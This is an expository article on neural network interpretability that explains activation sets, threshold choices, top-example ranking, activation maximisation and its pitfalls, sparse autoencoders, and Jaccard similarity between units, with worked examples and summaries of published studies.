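# Inputs that activate neural network units, and how activation sets change with depth

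## What is an activation set?

The activation set of a unit in a neural network is the set of inputs that activate the unit. A unit is one scalar output inside the network, and large networks have millions of them. To interpret a unit, researchers often run many inputs through the network, keep those on which the unit's output is high, and look for what these inputs have in common. They can also count the inputs in each set, compare the sets of two units, and track how the sets change from the first layers of the network to the last. Feature attribution, a more familiar tool, instead scores how much each input feature or internal unit contributed to one particular output.

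### Layers, units and activations

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. The simplest activation function in wide use is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero.

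Feucht and Bau (2024) give a small example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves this positive sum unchanged, so the unit is on for this input. Another unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU changes to zero, so this unit is off for the same input.

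In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the weights form a small filter that slides across the picture or the previous layer's output and produces a map with one number at each position. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the filter with its map a neuron, while others call the map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it. Treating the channel as the unit, with one activation per position, avoids this ambiguity.

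Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. The MLP expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values and then projects that list back down. An MLP neuron is one of these hidden values. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for taking the value before the projection down. The activation function acts on each hidden value separately, so individual values have a special status that the coordinates of the MLP's output lack. When they searched Llama 3.1 8B for the units behind subject–verb agreement, the circuits they found using hidden values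 were about a hundred times smaller than those they found using MLP outputs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies units that the original network does not have. It is a separate, small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and looked most closely at a version with 4,096 features. If **x** is the vector of neuron activations, the activation of feature *i* is

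$$f_i = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c}) + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the feature's learned weights and $b_i$ is its bias. The SAE first subtracts a second bias, $\mathbf{c}$, which all features share, from the neuron activations. A feature is therefore built like any other ReLU unit, except that its inputs are the activations of other units.

### What counts as one input

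An input is a whole image if the unit has a single value per image. For a convolutional channel, which has a value at each position in its map, an input is better defined as an image patch, the part of the image that can affect the value at one position. For an MLP neuron or an SAE feature in a language model, an input is a token in its context.

The input includes the context because the same token can activate a unit in one text but not in another. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script, where the model's tokenizer often splits a character into two tokens. The feature typically fires only on the last of them, a pattern that would be lost if whole sentences were the inputs. The choice of input also changes how often a unit counts as active. A channel that is active somewhere in a third of all images might be active at only one position in a hundred.

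### A table with eight inputs

Let *S* be a sample of inputs, *u*(*x*) the activation of unit *u* on input *x*, and τ a threshold. The activation set is then

$$A(u) = \{x \in S : u(x) > \tau\}$$

and the set size is the share of the sample that lies in it. Other names for set size are activation frequency and density. The table below has eight inputs, *a* to *h*, and three ReLU units with invented activations. The threshold is zero.

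| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U1** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/8 |
| **U2** | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| **U3** | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/8 |
| **Active units** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The rows give the activation sets U1 = {a, b, c, d}, U2 = {c, d, e} and U3 = {c, d}. The columns show which units each input activates. Input *c* activates all three units, and *f* activates none.

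Both readings of the table count the same nine cells above zero, out of 24. The average set size is therefore 9/24, or 37.5%, and the activation sparsity, the share of units that are off for an average input, is the remaining 62.5%. The two add up to 100% in any such table, so measuring a layer's sparsity also gives its average set size, but not how the sizes vary around that average. For example, two layers can have the same sparsity when one has units that are on about equally often and the other has a few units that are nearly always on and many that almost never are.

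In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) builds the same kind of table, with ones and zeros in the cells, and uses it to find dead units, whose activation sets are empty, and units that are on for every input. Whether a unit is dead depends on the sample. None of the three units above is dead, but all of them would be if the sample held only *f*, *g* and *h*. Kutomanov also compares units by the Jaccard similarity of their activation sets, which is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union.

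### The activation region

The activation region of a unit is its activation set taken over all possible inputs instead of a sample. A ReLU unit is on when a weighted sum of its layer's inputs exceeds a fixed value, so in the space of those inputs its region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the space of the network's inputs, only units in the first layer keep this shape. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the boundary of a deeper unit can bend wherever it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

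In some SAEs, a feature's activation set is also not a half-space. A Top-K SAE keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features on, so a feature with a positive score is off whenever *k* others score higher. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the activation set of such a feature can consist of several separate pieces.

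Measuring regions directly is rarely practical. Kutomanov points out that comparing two regions means computing the volumes of many-sided bodies in hundreds of dimensions, for which nobody has an efficient exact method. Kutomanov instead uses the share of sample points inside each region. But a sample covers very little of the space. A unit whose activation set contains only dogs, in a sample of photographs, could have a region full of images that nobody has shown to the network.

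The term "activation region" has another meaning in the mathematical literature. Hanin and Rolnick use it for a set of inputs that share the same on/off pattern across all units of a network. The table above has four such groups: {a, b}, where only U1 is on; {c, d}, where all three units are on; {e}, where only U2 is on; and {f, g, h}, where none is on. The activation set of U1 depends only on whether U1 is on, so it includes both {a, b} and {c, d}. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) documents how the details of the mathematical usage vary.

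### Three ways to set the threshold

The obvious threshold for a ReLU unit is zero, because the function outputs zero for every input at or below it. But this threshold counts weak activations the same as strong ones, and the two can differ in content. For example, Bricken and colleagues report that text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Arabic script therefore leaves about a fifth of the set above zero unexplained, but almost none of the set above 5.

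Another rule counts only activations above some share of the unit's maximum, such as half. In the table, this puts the cut-offs at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the sets shrink to {c, d} for U1, {d, e} for U2 and {c} for U3. The rule adjusts for units that run on different scales, but it depends on one extreme value. Removing *c* from the sample lowers the maximum of U3 from 5.0 to 0.4. Input *d*, which was far below the cut-off, is then in the set, although the unit has not changed.

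The remaining common rule takes a top quantile of activations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected the activations of each convolutional channel at every position of every image in their data set, then set the channel's threshold at the value that its activations exceeded at 0.5% of positions. They wanted to compare the areas where each channel was most active with areas that people had labelled, and they needed a cut-off that worked whatever the scale of a channel's activations. Feucht and Bau describe later work of the same kind that uses the top 1%.

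A quantile threshold gives every unit the same set size. If it keeps the top quarter of inputs for each unit, the sets in the table become {c, d}, {d, e} and {c, d}. All three have size 2/8, whereas the zero threshold gave 4/8, 3/8 and 2/8. A study that uses a quantile threshold can still compare what the sets contain and how far they overlap, but not whether their size changes with depth.

The rule fails for very selective units. The figures for the Arabic-script feature imply that it is on for at most about 0.16% of tokens (0.13 divided by 0.81), so a top-0.5% set would have to include tokens on which its activation is exactly zero.

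### Activation functions without an off state

Many current models do not use ReLU. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that designers of large language models prefer smoother functions such as GELU and Swish, which also goes by the name SiLU. Their formulas are

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z \cdot \Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Both multiply the incoming sum by a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1, where ReLU's gate jumps. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out what this does to SiLU: the output is negative for every negative input, reaches a lowest point, and returns towards zero far to the left. The lowest point is about −0.28, near z = −1.28. The output is exactly zero only at z = 0, and an output of −0.01 can come from a sum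 just under zero or from one around −6.5.

*Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the activations can be zero in language models trained to run with ReLU. Models with SiLU or GELU have no strict zeros (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*), though many of their values are close to zero. Most of these models also use a gated MLP, in which the hidden value is the SiLU or GELU output multiplied by a second weighted sum that can be positive or negative. A strongly negative hidden value may then matter as much to the next layer as a strongly positive one, but a rule of "above zero" would exclude it.

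So the researcher has to choose a threshold, usually on absolute values. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, CATS, which zeroes every SiLU output whose absolute value falls below a chosen percentile. If the percentile covers a whole layer, individual units can still have activation sets of different sizes, but their average size is fixed in advance, so comparing layers by that average is pointless. Szatkowski and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each input. They keep the largest absolute values in a layer until these add up to a share *p* of the layer's total, so the number of active units can vary between inputs and between layers. The result still depends on *p*, which they relate to performance by looking for the highest sparsity at which the model keeps 99% of it.

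SAE features with a ReLU encoder can be exactly zero even when the underlying model uses SiLU, so the sizes of their activation sets are easier to state. But those sizes depend on the SAE as much as on the model, because SAE training rewards keeping features off.

### Polysemantic units and meaning

Many activation sets mix inputs that people see as unrelated. Units with such sets are called polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues cite a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also report a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

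One proposed cause of neurons firing for several unrelated kinds of input is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the data than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Superposition can't be the only cause. Bricken and colleagues construct a case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the model gets that kind right and has to guess among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training that lowers this loss therefore favours the neuron that fires for two kinds.

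Zhang and colleagues question how much we learn about a unit by calling it "mixed". They observe that people in practice interpret an SAE feature from the examples that activate it, and conclude that a unit's meaning is best taken as that set of examples. Interpreting a unit then means aligning its set with sets that people have words for. On this view, the neuron for citations and Korean text has a definite meaning, but people have no word for it.

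Anyone can check a meaning defined this way, since two researchers with the same sample and threshold will get the same set. But weaknesses in the sample affect the result. If the sample held only *c*, *d* and *f*, the three units in the table would all have the activation set {c, d} and would count as having the same meaning. An activation set also shows only which inputs activate a unit. Bricken and colleagues call a feature understood only if they can also explain what changes in later layers when its activation changes, and if that explanation agrees with the inputs that activate it.

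## How do researchers find the inputs that activate a unit?

An activation set can hold thousands of inputs, too many to read, so researchers look at a selection. They can take the inputs with the highest activations or draw inputs from the whole range. They can also compute artificial inputs that maximize the activation or bring it to a chosen level. Different selections can lead researchers to interpret the same unit differently.

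### Ranking a dataset

Researchers usually run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and read the top few. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a current procedure that stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 inputs from them at random. It also cites earlier work in which showing more than 5 to 10 top examples brought little improvement.

Ranking takes little compute and uses real inputs. It needs no threshold, so it also works for activation functions without an off state. But the top of the list doesn't show which other inputs activate the unit, or how many. In the table with eight inputs, *c* comes first for both U1 and U3, although U1 is on for twice as many inputs as U3. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, add that a photograph contains much that is unrelated to the activation, so the list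 doesn't show which part of the photograph caused it. The inputs that would activate the unit most may also be missing from the dataset.

### The BERT illusion

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly can change completely with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, randomly selected Wikipedia text, and novels. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 values that can represent the whole sentence, and the researchers treated each value as a neuron.

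The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences were about events on a particular date. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who saw only one of these lists could have given the neuron a simple but wrong description.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top examples or a random draw. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the 768 values. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a role of its own. Neurons showed an average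 of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The samples were small, with five to eight neuron sets per corpus, but that can hardly explain the gap between 80% and 14%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy separate parts of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten often share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Some of the patterns may have been subjective, since one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. Outliers also contributed. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers left these sentences out.

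They did find some stable meaning when they looked beyond the top ten. They divided each neuron's activations into fifths and counted how often common words occurred in each fifth. In any one corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs had a word count that rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had such a trend in all four corpora, though chance alone would produce far fewer.

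These results are from 2021 and cover one small model, and the team checked earlier layers only informally. In response, later studies have collected more examples, including ones that activate the unit less strongly, and sorted them into groups.

### Sampling across the whole range

To sample across a unit's range of activations, researchers divide the range into bands and draw inputs from each. The bands can hold equal numbers of inputs, like the fifths in the BERT study, or have equal width. If a unit is very selective, almost all the inputs in even the top fifth of the sample would have zero activation. Bands of equal width over the positive activations avoid this, but they can make rare strong activations look as common as weak ones. For the Arabic-script feature, the top examples would be almost all Arabic, while the weakest band would be mostly other text.

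Partly in response to the BERT illusion, Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, ran 10,000 texts through GPT-2 small and kept examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's known maximum activation. If there were more than 100, he kept the first 100 he found instead of the highest 100, to catch behaviour that occurs below the peak.

Foote then grouped the examples by what had activated the neuron. For each example, he listed the products of incoming value and weight that the neuron sums. Two examples counted as similar if the same incoming values contributed to both activations. The examples for one neuron in layer 7 fell into six groups. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, ten randomly drawn examples would include the rare behaviour less than one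 time in five.

The 75% floor still excludes most of the range. Foote also used a single corpus, so his groups do not show whether a neuron would appear to have the same meaning on a different dataset.

For some units, the lowest activations are as informative as the highest. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys through a "digital twin", a model that predicts how each neuron responds to an image. Many of these neurons fire at a raised baseline rate, which some images increase and others suppress. The top images alone would not show what suppresses a neuron, so the study screens 1.2 million photographs for both the most and least activating images, after equalising their contrast so that it doesn't determine the ranking. The same argument applies to the hidden values of a gated MLP, which can be strongly negative.

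### Activation maximisation

Researchers can also compute an input instead of searching for one. Activation maximisation, or feature visualisation, starts from a random image and leaves the network's weights fixed. At each step it calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, then moves all pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán write the objective as

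$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x})$$

where *f*(**x**) is the unit's activation on image **x** and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regulariser, a term that favours realistic images. With a step size η, each update is

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\big(f(\mathbf{x}) + \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Without a regulariser, optimising an input to activate a unit usually produces noise that means nothing to people. Researchers have tried blurring the image, shifting it slightly at random and penalising extreme pixel values. Later, they also tried using a second network that generates realistic images.

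The objective can also target a combination of units. If **h** is the vector of a layer's activations and **v** the direction of interest, the standard choice is to maximise **h** · **v**. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) instead uses

$$\frac{(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v})^{n+1}}{(\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the standard objective multiplied by the *n*-th power of the cosine between **h** and **v**. An image then scores less if it raises **h** · **v** mainly by making all activations larger, without bringing **h** closer to the direction **v**.

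Optimisation has an advantage over ranking because it changes pixels according to their effect on the activation, whereas a photograph also contains details that may be irrelevant to the unit. The optimised image can also show something that no image in the dataset contains. But Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán note that the objective mostly produces the same image repeatedly, even if many different images activate the unit, and that real images seldom reach such high activations. The method is also harder to use on text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in small steps.

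### Unreliable visualisations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether optimised images tell us how a network handles real ones. They first built networks with misleading visualisations. To one network, they added a small classifier that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the images that arise during optimisation. Its output controls two gates, which pass on the original unit's activation for a photograph and a decoy unit's activation for an optimised image. The visualisation can then be anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, while the accuracy of the image network Inception-V1 falls only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

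They also did this without a classifier, by adding a term to each unit. Optimised images produce much higher activations than photographs, so they gave the term a bias negative enough to keep it at zero on every photograph. It dominates the unit's activation only during optimisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, another image network, all 512 units ended up with nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

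Such circuits matter to an auditor who did not train the model, but they do not arise by accident, so the team's tests on unmodified networks are more relevant to ordinary use. In Inception-V1, each unit in the last layer stands for a class, such as crocodiles. The researchers compared how crocodile photographs and the crocodile unit's visualisation activated the earlier layers. They scaled the similarity score so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore activates the crocodile unit mostly by a different route than photographs do.

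Geirhos and colleagues also counted dead channels, which are zero at every position of every ImageNet training image. These made up between 0.20% and 0.69% of channels in three ResNets, while Inception-V1 had none. Visualisations of dead channels looked no different from those of other channels. Artificial images can still activate a dead channel, and activation maximisation searches among such images. A visualisation therefore can't show that the network ever uses the channel.

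The study also includes a proof that visualisations cannot predict a unit's behaviour without strong assumptions about the network. Geirhos and colleagues propose building networks with properties that make visualisations more reliable. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use synthetic images to test a guess about a unit. They first guess from photographs what the unit responds to, then have a text-to-image model draw that concept and check whether the unit activates. Since the drawing depends on the words and not on the unit's gradient, it can't be tuned to the unit's peculiarities in the way an optimised image can.

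### Sampling the inverse set

Activation maximisation gives no control over how high the activation goes. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán had earlier proposed a method that does. They define the inverse set of a neuron as all valid inputs **x** for which

$$z_1 \le f(\mathbf{x}) \le z_2$$

where a valid input is one that looks natural and has pixel values in the permitted range. With $z_1$ at the threshold and no upper limit, the inverse set is the activation region without its unnatural images. For a simple linear unit, a formula describes the set exactly. For a deep network, they search for a varied sample of it.

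The search works on codes, lists of numbers that a generator network *G* turns into realistic images. A second network *E* summarises each image as a vector, so that distance reflects content more than individual pixels. The objective is

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_n} \sum_{i,j=1}^{n} \lVert E(G(\mathbf{c}_i)) - E(G(\mathbf{c}_j)) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_1 \le f(G(\mathbf{c}_i)) \le z_2 \ \text{for all } i$$

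The sum pushes the images apart, and the constraint keeps each one at the chosen activation level. Solving this for hundreds of images at once takes too much memory, so the method starts with ten random codes and optimizes them only until all ten images are inside the band. It then moves the codes in small steps that increase the distances between the images, and saves the images that stay inside the band. In most experiments, it needed about 85 of these steps to get from 10 images to 500.

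Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán applied this to CaffeNet, an older image classifier. One neuron in its last convolutional layer was already known as a face detector. The method produced mostly human faces for activations between 170 and 200, and furry dog faces for activations between 260 and 300. Someone who saw only the top examples might have labeled the neuron "dog faces", although human faces also activate it strongly. For the network's volcano unit, images with more lava and smoke gave higher activations, and some images showed lava with no volcano.

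The images were also more varied than those from an earlier sampling method. For the volcano unit, the average distance between images was 5.58, compared with 4.82 for the earlier method. But the objective maximises this same distance, so a higher score was expected. Variety also doesn't guarantee coverage, because the search can only find images that the generator can produce. Networks may also process synthetic images differently from real ones, though choosing an activation band within the range of real photographs at least avoids extreme activations.

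### Concept signals in the tail

Some recent evidence favours the top of the range. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) started with concepts that people had labelled in images and texts, such as "animal" or "joy". For each concept, they found a direction in a transformer's vector space and scored every token (in an image, a small patch) by how far its vector points that way. The score is a single number, like a unit's activation, although no unit in the network produces it.

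On a dataset of labelled surfaces, most tokens that belonged to a concept scored below the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. The share that scored above it grew with depth and levelled off in the middle layers at an average of about 40%. In early layers, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, so the strongest scores are not equally informative at every depth.

But one reliable token is enough to detect a concept somewhere in an image. Goldberg and colleagues counted a concept as present if any token exceeded a high threshold, and called such tokens SuperActivators. They tested this rule with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on six datasets and measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found. The rule beat the best alternative on each dataset by 6 to 14 points. On the COCO photographs, it scored 0.83, while asking the model directly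 whether the concept was present scored 0.69. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold, because lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens.

They explain the tail by the way attention works. Suppose that an attention head both reads and writes along the concept direction. The score $s_i$ of token *i* then changes from one layer to the next as

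$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma\, s_i s_j)$$

where λ and γ are positive constants and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens and so gains more itself. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gap between any two unequal scores grows at each layer, and that gaps near the top grow faster if the scores already have a long upper tail. With enough layers, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among high scores would fade, but real networks end before this happens. The proof takes the initial long tail as given and does not explain where it comes from.

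SAE features are an exception to this finding. For them, detection stayed competitive but worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of the tokens. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training, which favours features that are mostly off, has already removed much of the noise.

### Splitting the top examples

Even a clean set of top examples can mix several concepts. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses a unit's top examples to divide the unit. For each example, it multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the unit's corresponding weight and keeps the products as a list, the same quantity that Foote uses. It then clusters the lists, assuming that different concepts reach the unit through different units in the previous layer.

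Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the original weights. For example, a unit might respond to dogs, violins and oceans, and one incoming connection might contribute far more to the ocean examples than to the others. The ocean subunit then receives that connection's whole weight. If a connection doesn't contribute far more to one cluster than to the others, the subunits share its weight equally. The shares add up to the original weight, so the subunits together reproduce the unit's original sum on every input.

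Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a vision model, with ImageNet photographs. They scored how similar each unit's top images were to one another. The score was 36.2 for the original units, 56.9 for the best SAE and 64.9 for the subunits. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but fell by up to seven points with the other methods. In a separate ranking, AI judges placed the method second to a form of matrix factorisation that had lowered accuracy by six points.

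To check whether the subunits were also interpretable outside the tail, they chose one concept for each subunit and scored how well it predicted the subunit's activation on every image in the test set. The subunits scored 34.1, compared with 10.5 for the original units and 33.0 for the best SAE, so their advantage over SAEs is small. Most subunits have some activation on most inputs, and it can be negative. They therefore have no natural off state, and their activation sets depend on a chosen threshold.

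Ji and colleagues are more selective about which units to interpret. They divide the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by the median and keep the unit only if the ratio exceeds 10, because they reason that a unit with similar activations on most images has no clear preference. This works for units that are rarely at zero, but the ratio is undefined for a unit that is off on more than half of the images, because its median is zero. For each unit they keep, they take the top 20 images, crop them to the most active area, cluster the crops and match each cluster to phrases from a fixed list. They then use the text-to-image model to generate an image from each phrase.

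Ji and colleagues measure success by the share of drawings that push the unit's activation above the threshold for its top 1% of photographs. For one unit in a ResNet-18, 98% of the drawings of a "curly dense coat" passed this test but only 26% of those of "small round beards" did, although both descriptions came from the unit's top images. On a ResNet-50, their method averaged 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an established method. However, they calculated the 86% after discarding descriptions that scored below the initial average. Without this verification step, their method scores 73%, which is the fairer comparison. The test also covers only the unit's strongest activations, so a concept that reliably produces moderate activations would fail it.

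### The tail or the full set

Researchers disagree about how much of the activation range to examine. Goldberg and colleagues found that lower scores made detection worse, and Ji and colleagues warn that low activations lead to ambiguous interpretations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead compares descriptions with activations across all inputs, because top examples show only whether the strongest inputs fit a description. They don't show whether weaker ones fit it, or whether all inputs that fit the description activate the unit.

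Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Goldberg and colleagues know the concept in advance and want to find out whether an image contains it. They can ignore a weak token even if it belongs to the concept, because a stronger one will usually show that the concept is present. A researcher who starts with an unknown unit has no labels to check against, and the BERT study shows that the top examples can easily reflect the dataset. The face neuron in CaffeNet shows that even a correct description of the top examples can leave out much of what activates a unit.

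It is still unclear how much of the weaker range is noise, and the amount probably differs between kinds of unit. The Arabic-script feature suggests that weak activations can carry a lot of information. Only a quarter of the tokens that barely activate it are in Arabic script, so a single weak activation is poor evidence of Arabic. But that quarter is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training data.

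## How does Jaccard similarity compare two activation sets, and when does it mislead?

Jaccard similarity runs from 0, when two activation sets share no input, to 1, when they are identical. It is easy to compute and interpret for a single pair of units. But the score also depends on the sizes of the two sets, so it works poorly for comparing dense layers with sparse ones, or a broad unit with a narrow one. Other measures partly correct for this but have their own weaknesses.

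### The formula

For two activation sets *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the table with eight inputs, U1 = {a, b, c, d} and U2 = {c, d, e}. These sets share two inputs and contain five distinct inputs between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/5. U3 = {c, d} is a subset of both, and its similarity is 2/4 with U1 and 2/3 with U2. Researchers usually call the same ratio intersection over union (IoU) when one set is a labelled concept.

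Inputs *f*, *g* and *h* activate neither unit in any pair, so they don't affect the scores. Ignoring such inputs is useful for selective units. Suppose two unrelated units are each on for 1% of inputs. Both are off for about 98% of inputs, so a measure that counted every agreement would score the pair at 0.98, while their Jaccard similarity is about 0.005.

The Jaccard similarity of two empty sets is 0/0. Kutomanov defines it as 1 because the sets are identical, but removes dead units, whose activation sets are empty, before comparing layers. Otherwise, two layers could look similar only because both had many dead units.

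The Jaccard distance is 1 − *J*. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two units never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third. For example, U1 and U2 are 0.60 apart, and their distances to U3 are 0.50 and 0.33, which sum to 0.83.

Some studies report F1 instead, the score that Goldberg and colleagues used for concept detection. For two sets,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

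The second step works because |A| + |B| counts the shared inputs twice, so it equals |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B|. F1 ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard similarity but is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. For example, U1 and U2 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. The conversion holds for a single pair but not for an average over many pairs.

### Sets of different sizes

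The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger set. This puts a ceiling on the score:

$$J(A, B) \le \frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{\max(|A|, |B|)}$$

Suppose one unit is on for 1,000 pictures of dogs and another is on for only 100 of those pictures, all of poodles. The poodle set is inside the dog set, but their Jaccard similarity is only 100/1,000, or 0.1. Two units with 100 pictures each would get about the same score if they shared just 18. A low score can therefore come from either a weak relation between two units or a very close one.

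Containment separates the two cases. The containment of *A* in *B* is

$$C(A \to B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

All of the poodle set is in the dog set, but only 0.1 of the dog set is in the poodle set. For the two units that share 18 pictures, the fraction is 0.18 in both directions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which is about 0.18 for both pairs, so it fails to distinguish them, as Jaccard similarity does.

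But containment can also be high just because the containing set is large. If a unit is on for 95% of all inputs, its activation set will contain about 95% of any unrelated set. Containment in *B* is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the fraction of all inputs that are in *B*.

### Overlap by chance

Unrelated units also share inputs. If one unit is on for a share *p* of the sample, another is on for a share *q*, and the two are independent, they are both on for a share *pq*. At least one is on for *p* + *q* − *pq*. In a large sample, their Jaccard similarity is therefore about

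$$J_0 = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

The Jaccard similarity expected by chance is 0.33 for two units that are each on for half of the inputs, and 0.005 if each is on for 1%. If each is on for 90%, it is 0.82, and the score can't fall below 0.80 because the two sets have to overlap. A score of 0.3 is therefore slightly below chance for units that are on for half of the inputs, but about 60 times chance for units that are on for 1%. This means raw scores from dense and sparse layers are not comparable. If the average Jaccard similarity between units falls from one layer to the next, the units may have become more distinct, or they may be on less often.

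A shuffled baseline measures the same thing without a formula. The researcher randomly reorders one unit's row of activations, leaves the other row unchanged, and recomputes the score. Shuffling preserves both set sizes but destroys any relation between the units. In the eight-input table, half of all possible arrangements give U1 and U2 a score of at least 0.40, so their actual score, also 0.40, is no evidence that they are related. For U2 and U3, 3 of 28 arrangements reach the actual score of 0.67, which is still only weak evidence of a relation because the table has just eight inputs.

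The baseline for chance overlap needs more care when the inputs are tokens, because neighbouring tokens in a text often activate the same units. Two units that both respond to French will overlap, but so will two units that respond to different things in the same few documents. Shuffling single tokens makes both overlaps look well above chance. Swapping whole texts gives a fairer baseline because it keeps the order within each text.

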